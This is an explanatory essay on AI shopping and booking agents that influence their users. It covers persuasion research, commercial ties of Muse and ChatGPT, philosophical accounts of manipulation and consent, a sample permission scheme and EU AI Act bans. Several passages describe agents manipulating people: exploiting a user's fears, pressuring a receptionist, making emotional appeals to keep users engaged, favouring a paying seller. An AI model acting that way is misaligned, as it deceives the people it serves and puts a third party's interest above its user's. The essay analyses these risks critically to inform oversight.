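Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured such influence in money. They showed seven models pairs of closely matched headphones or coffee machines and added a sentence to one description, such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If S(g) is the share of choices it wins when it costs a fraction g more, the sentence's price-equivalent is

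PE = inf {g : S(g) ≤ ½},

the smallest premium that cancels its effect. Six of the variations won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a $200 pair of headphones, the strongest would be worth about $43.

A high price-equivalent isn't always a mistake, because popularity can be a sign of quality. But one of the largest came from describing a product with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" when its rival's description said "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which is the same return rate.

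Most of this evidence comes from models that have since been replaced. Each generation followed instructions better in the mock store, so some of the biases may have shrunk too. But they may persist, and Cherep (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, reports similar sensitivity in a task originally designed for people. Advertisers are also starting to address agents directly. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies MCP servers that deliver advertising, which an agent could receive while using a tool for its user.

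### Influence on other people

According to PPC Land, Meta promotes Muse as able to negotiate for its user, such as by getting a higher price for a car or lowering a bill. The other person may not know that an AI is trying to persuade them. Usman didn't know this when he and Muse agreed on a price for Matt Robb's keyboard.

The closest evidence comes from the 2026 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, who didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In one trial, people discussed the charity Save the Children and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Donating part of a bonus is a small decision, and a receptionist with a full schedule may be harder to persuade.

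In simulated bargaining cited by Buecheler and colleagues, AI sellers also got higher prices when told to anchor, meaning to open with a figure that pulls the negotiation their way. Telling the other side that they're dealing with an AI may not help much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

### Commercial ties of Muse and ChatGPT

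Muse had no advertising when it launched in September 2026. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the company was exploring commerce as another source of revenue. Meta also said it doesn't share Muse conversations or the data on a user's virtual machine with its advertising systems. PPC Land doubts that this separation will last, since Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026. Neither of Meta's statements rules out a commission when Muse sends a user to a particular shop.

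Shops can also benefit without paying. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected Muse's code, found that it gets products either by searching the web, which is slow and unreliable, or from Shopify's catalog. Shops in the catalog may therefore have an advantage. Muse also has an "Ideas" tab with suggestions based on the user's goals and habits, so it can influence people who haven't asked it for anything.

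OpenAI and the payment company Stripe introduced Instant Checkout in ChatGPT in September 2025. OpenAI said that merchants would pay a fee on each sale but that this wouldn't give their products preference in the results. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT could consider whether each offered Instant Checkout. In January 2026, OpenAI said it would test ads for US users on its free plan and the low-cost Go plan. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from answers, and not let them affect what ChatGPT said. These statements predate dots, which OpenAI sells with plans it said would stay ad-free.

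If OpenAI keeps its promise, its ads will resemble the neutral placement that had little effect in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. Keeping advertisers out of the answers probably protects users more than the label does. Other companies place ads closer to the answers. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), Google may show them within its AI Overviews in some markets.

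### Months of use and access to accounts

Nearly all the persuasion and shopping studies measured a single conversation or choice, whereas an agent may advise the same person for years. The political effects faded. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 trials, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. But even a brief effect can change which dentist Ana chooses, because she may book within a minute of reading the agent's list.

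Longer studies have mostly looked at how people relate to chatbots. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile from a survey, and the rest had neither. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot over time and became slightly more willing to take its advice, by about 0.08 standard deviations per session.

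Memory and profiles made no difference to how close people felt to the chatbot or how many impossible suggestions they accepted. People whose chatbot had memory accepted a larger number of plausible suggestions, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests. After the first day, both personalized groups were less willing to take advice than the others, perhaps because the personal tone felt presumptuous.

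Other trials also found small effects or none. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week experiment in which 1,364 people used a flattering or a neutral AI. On a seven-point scale, the gap between their inclination to ask AI for advice and their inclination to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller with the flattering AI. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) reports that a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues found no significant effects from the types of chatbot and conversation it assigned. Heavier users had worse outcomes, but they chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavier use may not have been the cause.

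These longer trials suggest that a few weeks of conversation change people's reliance on AI only slightly. None of them gave the AI access to people's accounts or let it act for them, so they don't show what happens when an agent also makes the shortlists and the bookings. There is much stronger evidence that agents can steer individual choices, especially when someone has instructed them to. Even a small effect could add up, since an agent that helped with ten choices a week and changed 5% of them would change 26 in a year.

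Long-term access also makes the influence harder to measure. Suppose Ana's agent learns her tastes from her past bookings and purchases. After a year, many of these will have come from its own shortlists. If it then recommends an expensive dentist because she has often chosen expensive services, the recommendation will seem to match her tastes, even if she chose those services because the agent listed them first.

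## Can a person validly consent to being influenced by an agent?

Suppose Ana knows that she puts off going to the dentist, so she tells her agent to do whatever it takes to get her to book an appointment. She has asked the agent to influence her, which few people do when they connect one. Whether her request makes the influence acceptable depends on the methods the agent uses and whether she can still judge them fairly once they have started to affect her.

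### From persuasion to coercion

An agent could steer Ana toward Harbor Dental in several ways. Rational persuasion gives her true and relevant reasons, for example that the practice has a slot on Thursday and asks for the smallest deposit. A nudge, a term introduced by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, subtly changes the context in which she chooses without removing any options, as when the agent puts Harbor Dental at the top of the list. Coercion leaves her no acceptable alternative, as it would if the agent locked her out of her mail until she booked.

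Manipulation is usually thought to differ from both persuasion and coercion, but philosophers disagree about what it is. If the agent frightened Ana into booking by bringing up a painful extraction she had once described to a friend, many people would call that manipulation. Nudges are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a surgeon who says that an operation has a 90% survival rate, knowing that fewer patients would agree if told it had a 10% fatality rate. Both figures are true, and the surgeon has to mention one of them first. Philosophers still disagree about whether it is manipulative to choose the one that makes patients more likely to agree.

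### Which accounts of manipulation leave room for consent?

Suppose Ana is always late, so she tells her agent to list her appointments 15 minutes early and not to remind her that it does. Months later, the agent tells her that a 3:00 appointment is at 2:45, and she arrives on time. The main accounts of manipulation differ on this case.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Ana may have forgotten her rule, but she made it and can look it up, so on their account the agent hasn't manipulated her. Consent matters on this account because it requires disclosure, and an influence that has been disclosed is no longer hidden. A common objection is that nagging and guilt trips happen in the open and still seem manipulative.

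Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) starts from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what a person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Someone acts manipulatively if he tries to move another person away from what he regards as her ideals. This definition doesn't mention consent, so telling Ana the false time is manipulation even though she asked for it. Describing a toothache vividly so that she takes it as seriously as she should would instead count as a kind of counsel, whether or not she had agreed to it.

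Some accounts hold that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, while others hold that it makes her respond worse to the reasons she has. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator uses the victim's own reasoning to serve the manipulator's ends. He thinks this is true even when the victim wants to pursue the same goal, because the manipulator doesn't leave her free to choose whether and how to pursue it. The false time gives Ana bad information to reason from, and on Renzo's view, the fact that punctuality was her own goal isn't enough to rule out manipulation. But she also chose the method, so she could reply that the agent imposed nothing on her.

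An influence can also be manipulative without being wrong. Martin Wilkinson, who teaches politics at the University of Auckland, thinks that manipulation may not be wrong at all if the target agrees to it, because it then leaves her autonomy intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that a play can manipulate its audience's emotions without wronging them. This seems the best way to understand Ana's case, in which her agent deceives her about the time but she has no complaint.

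All of this is simpler when the influencer is a person. Noggle's definition depends on what the influencer intends, and a language model may not intend anything. Software that tests many messages and keeps those that produce the most bookings could end up using guilt trips that nobody planned. Michael Klenk's account handles such cases better because he defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them any reasons. A company that measures which messages work but never asks why would be careless in this sense. It also couldn't obtain Ana's informed consent, since it couldn't tell her what she was agreeing to.

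### Coaches, reminders and Ulysses

People often ask others to influence them. A runner hires a coach to push her on mornings when she would rather stay in bed, and a patient asks a friend to keep reminding him about a check-up. Wilkinson took eight years to join a pension scheme and says he would have welcomed one that enrolled him unless he opted out. In *Judging Nudging* (2017), Nys and Engelen argue that even manipulative nudges can be justified, for instance when they preserve people's autonomy. A friend might use a guilt trip to keep someone from returning to an abusive partner she had freely decided to leave. It would be better to help her without manipulation, but the guilt trip at least supports her own decision.

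The classic case of binding one's later self is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks. He tells his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tighten the ropes if he begs for release. They are right to ignore him when he begs.

Ulysses's earlier consent is convincing because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him and chose the remedy himself. The arrangement also ended once the ship had passed, and the crew gained nothing by keeping him tied up. Ana's "whatever it takes" has no such limits. Her consent would be much closer to his if she said, "Message me every morning until I book, and if I tell you to stop before Friday, ignore me."

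Even that instruction conflicts with O'Neill's test that people should be able to withdraw consent easily. If Ana tells the agent on Wednesday to stop, she may be making the excuse she predicted, or she may have lost her job and be unable to afford a dentist. Ulysses' crew could be fairly sure that his shouts would tell them nothing new, but the agent can't assume that about Ana's message. It should keep going only where a mistake would do her little harm, such as sending two more unwanted reminders, and never where it could spend her money.

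### Do nudges still work when people know about them?

Consent requires disclosure. If disclosing an influence stopped it from working, people could consent only to influences that had no effect. The philosopher Luc Bovens raised this problem in 2009 when he wrote that nudges "work best in the dark".

The experiments so far don't support him. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications that compared disclosed nudges with undisclosed ones. Disclosure made nudges change people's behavior more, and had no detectable effect on outcomes such as how people saw the nudge or whoever was behind it. A summary published by the University of Pennsylvania separates 87 tests by what the researchers disclosed. Disclosure helped in 38% of them and made no difference in 60%. Explaining how the nudge worked was the only kind of disclosure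 that significantly increased its effect.

One possible reason is that people take a disclosed nudge as advice. Most of these studies used defaults, where one option takes effect unless the person picks another. Someone who learns that a default is meant to steer her toward that option may read it as a recommendation and follow it.

This evidence has large gaps. Defaults account for 88% of the results that Bruns and colleagues collected, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. Few included a group that received no nudge, which researchers need to tell whether the nudge had any effect. Among those that did, disclosure made no significant difference. *Transparency and nudging*, a review of such experiments, also finds conceptual and methodological problems that limit the conclusions researchers can draw.

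Disclosure is also simpler for a default than for an agent. Bruns and colleagues note that a notice can reveal that a nudge exists, what it is for, how it works or who is behind it. One sentence can cover all of this for a preselected box. An agent may influence Ana through the order of a list in one message and the tone of a reminder in the next, with a different purpose each time.

These results suggest that people can agree to an influence and still benefit from it, but also that a notice gives little protection to someone who hasn't agreed. In experiments on personalized AI advice, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that people felt more influenced when the AI used details of their situation, but noticing this didn't appear to help them resist or change their opinion of the AI. People may also fail to notice the influence. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites research in which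 users mistook some manipulative AI behavior for ordinary help.

In *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, Dowding and Oprea propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. For Ana, a useful version would check whether she would approve of how the agent chose her dentist if she knew all about it. Checking only whether she would still pick the same dentist isn't enough, since people often go along with influences they know about.

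### The circularity argument

Disclosure can't solve a deeper problem, which is that the influence may change the person who has to consent to it. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, argues that however well informed a person is, she hasn't consented if the decision wasn't really hers. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes an "autonomy trap", in which people who consent to AI training on their data enable systems that may later shape their choices. For an agent that works for someone over months or years, the worry can be stated as an argument:

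1. Consent to a continuing influence must itself continue, so the person has to be able to renew or withdraw it.
2. An agent's influence can change the judgment she uses to renew or withdraw it.
3. If the influence produced her "yes", that "yes" can't justify the influence.
4. Her "yes" alone doesn't reveal whether the influence produced it.
5. Therefore, her later "yes" can't by itself show that the influence is justified.

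Ana's renewed consent might be valid, but neither she nor the company could show that it is by pointing to her answer.

The first premise is true of open-ended influence, but not of influence with a set end. Ulysses consented once, for one voyage. Similarly, if Ana asks for a week of reminders, her request covers the whole week, so she doesn't need to renew her consent.

The second premise is plausible, though the long-term chatbot trials described earlier didn't measure whether an AI made people more willing to let it influence them. The closest evidence is research, cited in *When History Overrides Intent*, showing that AI companions can keep people talking by making emotional appeals when they try to say goodbye. If Ana tried to switch off her agent's suggestions, it could list everything she would miss. It could also ask her to renew on a day when it had just saved her $50. The premise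 requires only that such things can happen, but how much it matters in practice depends on how often they do, which nobody has measured.

The third premise is too strong. A coach may change what a runner enjoys, but if the runner signs up for another year because she has come to love running, the decision is still her own. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks when the history of a preference undermines consent based on it. He describes Holt, who never wanted children but has one under unjust pressure from a partner and society. Raising the child changes what Holt values. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew considers that consent fully effective, because the new preference came from close attention to what being a parent is like.

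He contrasts Holt with someone who agrees to risky surgery after a lifetime of being taught that only productive lives have value. The second person's consent is weaker because her society gave her no access to other ways of thinking. He thinks the strength of consent depends on how much room and how many resources people have to make up their own minds.

Pettigrew writes about unjust social pressure, but his distinction also fits agents well. If Ana's agent talks her into trying a dentist and she likes the treatment, she can judge the agent's advice by her own experience. If it never mentions the dentists she might have preferred, she approves of its advice partly because it has hidden the alternatives. Only her approval in the second case has the defect described in the third premise.

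The fourth premise is true of the "yes" alone, but other evidence could help. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast an AI system may shift a person's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline such as minimal intervention. In simplified form, if dₜ is the shift at step t, then

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ ≤ B, and each dₜ ≤ δ,

where B is the total the system may use and δ is the most it may use at once. With B at 10 points and δ at 2, an agent could use up its whole allowance in five steps. The hard part is measuring dₜ, because nobody can observe the Ana who never had the agent.

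### Ways out of the circle

One reply to the argument is that a company can get consent before the influence begins. Ana's first "yes" can't be a product of influence that hasn't happened yet. But she gives it when she knows least about what the agent will do, and on a screen the company designed. For some people, the influence has also already begun. Many people who use dots, for example, will already have taken advice from ChatGPT for years. Consent in advance is most convincing when it covers a stated purpose and method and then expires, as Ulysses' did.

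Another reply is to give people periods without the influence. Some laws let buyers cancel a purchase within a few days. Wilkinson points out that these cooling-off periods needn't be manipulative, because whoever requires them may not care what the buyer decides. An agent product could similarly turn off its recommendations for a while before asking Ana whether she wants them back.

The break might have to be long, since part of the effect of the political conversations described earlier remained after a month. Even after a break, Ana's records would still contain choices the agent had shaped.

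A lighter version would give her a neutral list, in random order and without comments, for one task in ten. Suppose she makes ten choices a week, about half of which would go to the company's partners anyway, and the agent's advice raises that share by five percentage points. After a year, she would have 52 neutral choices to compare with 468 others. The standard error of the difference would be about

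√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/52 + 1/468)) ≈ 0.07,

or seven points, so she couldn't distinguish a five-point shift from chance. Pooling the records of 1,000 similar users would reduce the error to about a quarter of a point. The company could therefore detect the influence easily, while Ana could not detect it on her own.

That is a good reason to have someone else review the influence, which is the third reply. Ulysses relied on a crew who couldn't hear the song. For Ana, the reviewer could be a friend, a consumer group or a regulator with access to pooled results. Reviewers should look at what the agent did and not just ask its users how they feel. As *Annie, Are You Okay?* notes, people's reports about an AI don't fully account for what it has led them to do.

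A reviewer can't consent for Ana, though. If a consumer group finds that an agent's recommendations are honest, she has more reason to trust her own consent, but she still has to give it. Review can also reduce her privacy, since a friend who checks why the agent suggested a dentist may have to read the messages it relied on. Together, the replies make it reasonable to rely on consent when the influence is limited and someone outside can check it. They give much less support for relying on consent when the request is something like "help me make better choices", which has no end point and gives a reviewer nothing definite to check.

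### Does everyday influence need permission?

Asking for consent to influence someone may seem excessive. Waiters recommend dishes and job applicants dress up to impress interviewers without asking for consent. On Manson and O'Neill's view, consent waives a norm that would otherwise forbid something, and no norm forbids giving someone a good reason. An agent that asked permission before telling Ana that a dentist was cheaper would only annoy her. It also can't avoid nudging her, because it has to list some dentist first.

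This objection succeeds for honest reasons and for orderings that nobody chose in order to steer her, but it doesn't excuse every ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man on a crowded subway train who can't help bumping into people, and who uses this as cover to push a job rival out the door. He could still have avoided the push. Similarly, the agent's company isn't entitled to sell the first spot just because some dentist has to come first.

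An agent's role also differs from a waiter's. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of a relationship, and those terms vary. People expect a car dealer to flatter them. Noggle thinks that friends implicitly agree not to manipulate each other, because friendship depends on trust and on wanting what is good for the other person. Companies offer an agent as something that works for its user, so she is less wary of it, even though it isn't a friend. She would have more reason to object to a misleading remark from her agent than to the same remark in an advertisement.

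Ana's agent may also know things that a stranger couldn't, such as that she is afraid of needles, when she gets paid and which friend's opinion she trusts. She shared these facts to get help with tasks, or wrote them to someone else. When she let the agent read her mail, she didn't agree to let it use her fears to persuade her. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) points out that influence with a desirable goal can still bypass a person's reasoning or consent.

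In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents didn't want AI to try to influence them at all, mostly because they wanted to make their own decisions or worried about bias. Some suspected that commercial companies or governments were behind that bias.

Their suspicion matters most when the agent may serve another party. Ana might happily let an agent push her toward any good dentist, but refuse if she knew one of them was paying for it. Her consent to the unpaid version doesn't cover the paid one, even if every message she receives is the same. She also can't consent for the receptionist. If the agent plays on the receptionist's sympathy to get the earlier slot Ana asked for, the receptionist hasn't agreed to that.

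## How could permission for influence be divided?

If Ana wants her agent to influence her in some ways and not others, she needs a way to tell it which. OAuth scopes don't help, because they describe access to accounts, not how the agent may influence her opinions. Phones, websites and social networks have a few controls over influence that are a reasonable place to start.

### Controls that already exist

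Notification permission lets an app or site contact someone who isn't using it. A single switch for this permission is crude, because a patient who wants notifications from her dentist's app about a moved appointment must also accept ads for teeth whitening. Since 2017, Android has let apps sort their notifications into channels that users can turn off separately, but the developer decides which messages go in which channel. Apple's App Store rules require a separate opt-in for marketing notifications, which divides the permission by purpose, although the phone can't detect a message's purpose.

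Switches for personalized advertising control which information a company uses to choose an ad. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that a user who turns personalization off still sees ads, based on her current conversation and basic context like her general location. If she leaves it on, OpenAI may also use her past chats, her memories and how she reacted to earlier ads. To avoid ads altogether, she has to pay for a higher plan or accept fewer messages and tools on the free one. Similarly, Meta agreed to let Facebook and Instagram users in the EU choose between fully personalized and less personalized ads starting in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *EU Says Meta to Give Users Choice on Personalized Ads Under DMA* (2025).

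OpenAI also bars ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, though it decides whether a search for a dentist counts as personal health.

The EU's Digital Services Act covers recommender systems, the software that decides what people see and in what order. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of these systems that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's data and behavior. Under Article 27, people must be able to find the setting for this easily and change their choice at any time. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that ads are recommendations too, so people should also be able to turn off profiling for them.

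This is the closest of the three controls to what Ana needs, since a shortlist of dentists is also a ranking. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a court case about this kind of control. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025 because Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling but switched users back to the profiled one when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. On 2 October, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to keep the user's choice, partly because having to choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue". Meta changed its apps for Dutch users in January 2026, lost its appeal in March, and has since gone to the Dutch Supreme Court. An influence permission that reset with every new chat would have the same fault.

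A company can also make users lose something unrelated when they opt out. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, alleges in its *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) that YouTube users can escape profiling only by turning off their watch history and losing the record of what they have watched. This is a campaign group's account, not a ruling. An agent product could easily do something similar by making Ana give up the agent's memory of her appointments to stop it from using that memory to persuade her.

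People seem to make little use of these controls. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's report *Measuring Risk* (2026) found in documents from US lawsuits that Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't turn on optional reminders to take a break. The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* calls European use of the feeds without profiling "modest" but gives no figure. The European Commission didn't have good figures either, and in August 2025 it invited bids for research on how often people change such settings.

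If few people turn off a feed's ranking, it could be because they like the standard feed or because they can't find the switch. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told journalists in Australia that when people turn ranking off, their satisfaction falls sharply and their engagement drops by as much as half. Lower satisfaction is a reason for users to leave ranking on, but lower engagement also gives Instagram a reason to make the switch hard to find. Australia is considering a law that would make platforms ask users whether they want to turn ranking off. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that users seldom dismiss its ads, but this is weak evidence that they want them, since scrolling past an ad is easier than dismissing it.

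### Eight things a permission could specify

*ComBodied Agents* (2026), which concerns agents with long-term access to a person's life, recommends that consent specify what the agent may sense, remember, infer, share, recommend and execute. Permission to "recommend" is the most directly about influence, but it would cover both honest advice and paid promotion. *Annie, Are You Okay?* recommends that an agent reveal which outcome it favors, whose objective that outcome serves, and how personal information changed its argument. Jenkins and colleagues add that similar interventions can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on whose interests they serve, what the user understands and whether she can still choose freely.

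Together with the existing controls, these proposals suggest eight dimensions:

| Dimension | What it settles | Closest existing control |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Which decisions the agent may try to affect | OpenAI's exclusion of ads near health and politics |
| Purpose | What the influence is supposed to achieve | Apple's separate opt-in for marketing notifications |
| Interest | Who may profit from it | Ad-free plans |
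| Technique | How the agent may influence someone | Feeds without profiling |
| Initiative | Whether the agent may raise a matter unasked | Notification permission |
| Frequency | How often it may try | Chrome's cap on messages from disruptive sites |
| People | Whom it may influence | Do-not-call registers, which the recipient controls |
| Duration | When the permission ends | One-time permissions on phones |

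An agent's purpose in influencing a user is easy to confuse with the user's interest. An agent might remind Ana to have a dental check-up because she is overdue, or because a clinic that pays the agent's company has empty slots. The reminder could be good for her teeth in both cases, but in the second its purpose is to fill the clinic's schedule.

A permission to influence also needs to cover what happens to the information the agent has gathered once the permission ends. If Ana lets the agent study her habits to motivate her and then withdraws that permission, the agent may still have its notes on what works on her. For large platforms, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) says that while a user has the feed without profiling turned on, the platform should stop collecting data to profile her for the profiled feed. It also says platforms should present the two feeds equally and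 not nudge people toward the profiled one. An agent should likewise stop adding to its notes once the permission ends, and should delete them unless Ana wants them for something else.

### A sample permission for the dentist search

The permission below is an illustration of what Ana might approve before the search begins:

```
ILLUSTRATION ONLY
Subject:     choosing and booking one dental visit
Purpose:     a visit next week at a price Ana accepts
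Interest:    no payment to the agent's company may affect the order
             or wording; report other paid rankings if known
Technique:   true, relevant reasons and comparisons;
             no false urgency, no use of her fears
Initiative:  only to report a dentist's reply or a slot about to go
Frequency:   at most two unrequested messages a day
People:      Ana; receptionists, by honest request
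             and one follow-up
Duration:    until she has a booking, or 11 December 2026
```

Suppose Harbor Dental pays the agent's company $20 for each booking, and the agent lists it first. If the payment moved it up the list, the agent has broken the "Interest" line. But the permission doesn't exclude clinics that pay, and Harbor Dental may deserve first place anyway. Ana would see the same list in both cases. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent finds an item offered at $425 and $450 and picks the more expensive offer because its company has a deal with that seller.

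Payments can also affect the list without reaching the agent's company. The agent might find dentists through a booking site that ranks clinics higher if they pay. Jenkins and colleagues include advertisers, platform operators and tool providers among the parties that can shape an agent's behavior through contracts, default settings and commercial incentives. The agent's company can promise not to sell places on Ana's list, but it can't promise that no clinic has paid for a better position on another site. The sample therefore bans the company from selling places, and requires the agent to report payments made to others only if it knows about them.

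In the second case, the agent looks through Ana's mail for her old dentist's address and finds several messages about headaches and poor sleep. It suggests that she ask the new dentist whether she grinds her teeth. The suggestion is arguably about her dental visit, so it fits the "Subject" line, but the "Initiative" line forbids it. Many people would welcome the advice, but others would feel the agent had been snooping. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers people's motivations from what they do, raises the concerns that AI suggestions often sound authoritative while hiding the judgments behind them, and that people may be uncomfortable with how much a system has worked out about them.

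Ana could decide at setup whether she wants unrequested health suggestions. If the agent asked only after finding something, "I noticed something about your health. Do you want to know?" would frighten most people into saying yes. Genetic testing is a better model, since laboratories often ask patients before the test whether they want to hear about serious risks unrelated to the reason for it. Ana might refuse health suggestions in general but allow warnings of immediate danger, for example if a dentist prescribes a drug she is allergic to.

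In the third case, a receptionist says that nothing is free until January. The permission allows the agent to ask her to get in touch if someone cancels. The agent could also tell her that Ana's tooth hurts, if that is true and Ana has agreed to share it, because a receptionist needs to know which patients are in pain. It couldn't invent the pain or write every hour until she gives in.

However, the "People" line limits only Ana's own agent. If she deleted it, the agent still wouldn't be entitled to lie to the receptionist, because Ana has no right to give that permission. The clinic could state its own terms, such as one message per patient about cancellations, and agents could check those terms before writing. Do-not-call registers similarly let the person who would get the call decide whether to allow it.

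### Who would enforce it?

Ana's mail company can refuse a request that goes beyond the agent's access. But when the agent gives her advice, the advice goes straight from the agent's company to her screen, so no outside company can block it. The agent's company would be checking its own advice against her permission.

There are exceptions when influence passes through someone else's system. Ana's phone can count and block notifications, and her mail company could limit how many messages go to one address. The receptionist can read what she receives, so she has evidence if an agent pesters her. But a limit on notifications doesn't stop the agent from repeating a suggestion the next time Ana opens the chat.

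Techniques are harder to police because the same words can be advice or pressure. "Slots for next week are going fast" is useful if the agent has seen three fill since morning, but manipulative if the agent doesn't know how quickly they are filling. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that current frameworks don't reliably distinguish helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation by agents. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, asks each organization to write criteria suited to its own context and monitor interactions against them. This is practical, but it lets a company decide what counts as manipulation by its own product.

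A permission could avoid some of these arguments by listing specific acts, such as stating something false, showing a countdown, repeating a suggestion after Ana has said no, or using a fact from her private mail to argue for a clinic. These are easier to recognize than "manipulation", but any list will miss tactics nobody has thought of.

The number of choices is also a problem. Eight dimensions with three settings each would give 3⁸ = 6,561 possible permissions. Users could instead answer one question per dimension, but for ten kinds of task that comes to 80 questions. Asking in the middle of a task has the usual burdens of a runtime prompt, and the prompt can itself influence the user. If the agent asks, "May I explain why Harbor Dental is best for you?", it has already recommended Harbor Dental before Ana can answer.

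A product could instead offer three presets, such as "just list the options", "give me advice" and "push me", and let people change individual settings. The agent should be equally honest in all three. The rule on payments is more debatable. Some people might accept paid placement in exchange for a free agent, much as they accept ads in free ChatGPT. They would need to know which results were paid for, and the agent shouldn't make a purchase based on paid placement without asking.

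### What an auditor could check

The DSA requires independent audits of large platforms, but the results so far aren't encouraging. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined how auditors had tested the controls over recommender systems. EY, which audited Facebook and Instagram, inspected the services and concluded that the control was "directly and easily accessible". The Amsterdam court reached the opposite conclusion about several parts of both apps. The auditors may have seen a different version, but the disagreement suggests that checking whether a setting exists is not enough. The paper also criticizes the audits for overlooking how people experience these controls, including whether they understand them and notice any change in what they see.

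Frequency and duration would be the easiest dimensions to audit, since a log shows how many messages the agent sent and whether it sent any after the permission expired. A log would also show whom the agent wrote to. Initiative is nearly as easy to audit, because an auditor can look for messages that don't respond to a request or a permitted event. Subject is harder, because an auditor has to read the messages, and people will sometimes disagree about whether, for example, a message about teeth grinding is part of a search for a dentist.

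To check whose interest the agent serves, an auditor needs to see the company's contracts and run tests. Suppose 3 of the 12 practices near Ana pay the company, and the auditor makes 100 requests for a dentist from test accounts. If payment has no effect and the paying practices are no better than the rest, one of them should come first about 25 times. The standard error is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 100) ≈ 0.043,

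or about four requests. If a paying practice came first 40 times, chance would be a poor explanation. The paying practices might simply be better, so the auditor should also compare each one's position before and after it began to pay. Even then, a test account doesn't contain years of someone's mail, and the agent may treat Ana differently from an account that was created last week.

Auditors can sample an agent's techniques for influencing users but can't count them. They could start with *DarkBench*, a set of tests for manipulative behavior by language models, and human reviewers could read a random selection of real conversations if users agreed. Purpose is the hardest to audit because logs record only what the agent did. An auditor could look at how the company decides which version of the agent to keep. If staff choose the version that sends the most people to paying clinics, that is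 good evidence of the agent's purpose, even if the settings page states a different one.

Auditors also need to measure the effect on users. *Annie, Are You Okay?* recommends looking at how far people move from their initial judgment, or at what they do afterward. Volunteers could rank dentists from a plain table of facts, hear the agent's advice, and rank them again. Good advice also changes minds, so the auditor would look specifically for shifts toward the clinics that pay. Complaints would help too, but people often don't recognize manipulation well enough to complain about it.

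Researchers have begun to build tests of this kind. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), commissioned by a Stanford project on loyal agents, sets out a method and a dataset for evaluating "observable contractual loyalty". The focus on observable loyalty is sensible because an auditor can compare an agent's conduct with what its company promised without determining what the model intended.

### Bans on manipulation

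All of this leaves a lot for Ana to set and for someone else to check. A law could simply prohibit the worst kinds of influence, and the EU's AI Act already does. Article 5 has banned certain manipulative AI practices since 2 February 2025. Amendments in 2026 added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The ban on manipulation remains in force, and breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. (For small companies, it is whichever is lower.)

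FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, sets out what has to be true for the ban to apply, based on the European Commission's guidelines:

1. A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These aim to distort people's behavior materially, or have that effect, so that someone makes a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made.
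4. The result is significant harm to her or someone else, or is reasonably likely to be.
5. There is a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behavior and the harm.

The ban doesn't require the company to intend the manipulation. It can also apply when a person knows about the technique but can't resist it, so telling Ana about a technique wouldn't necessarily make it lawful.

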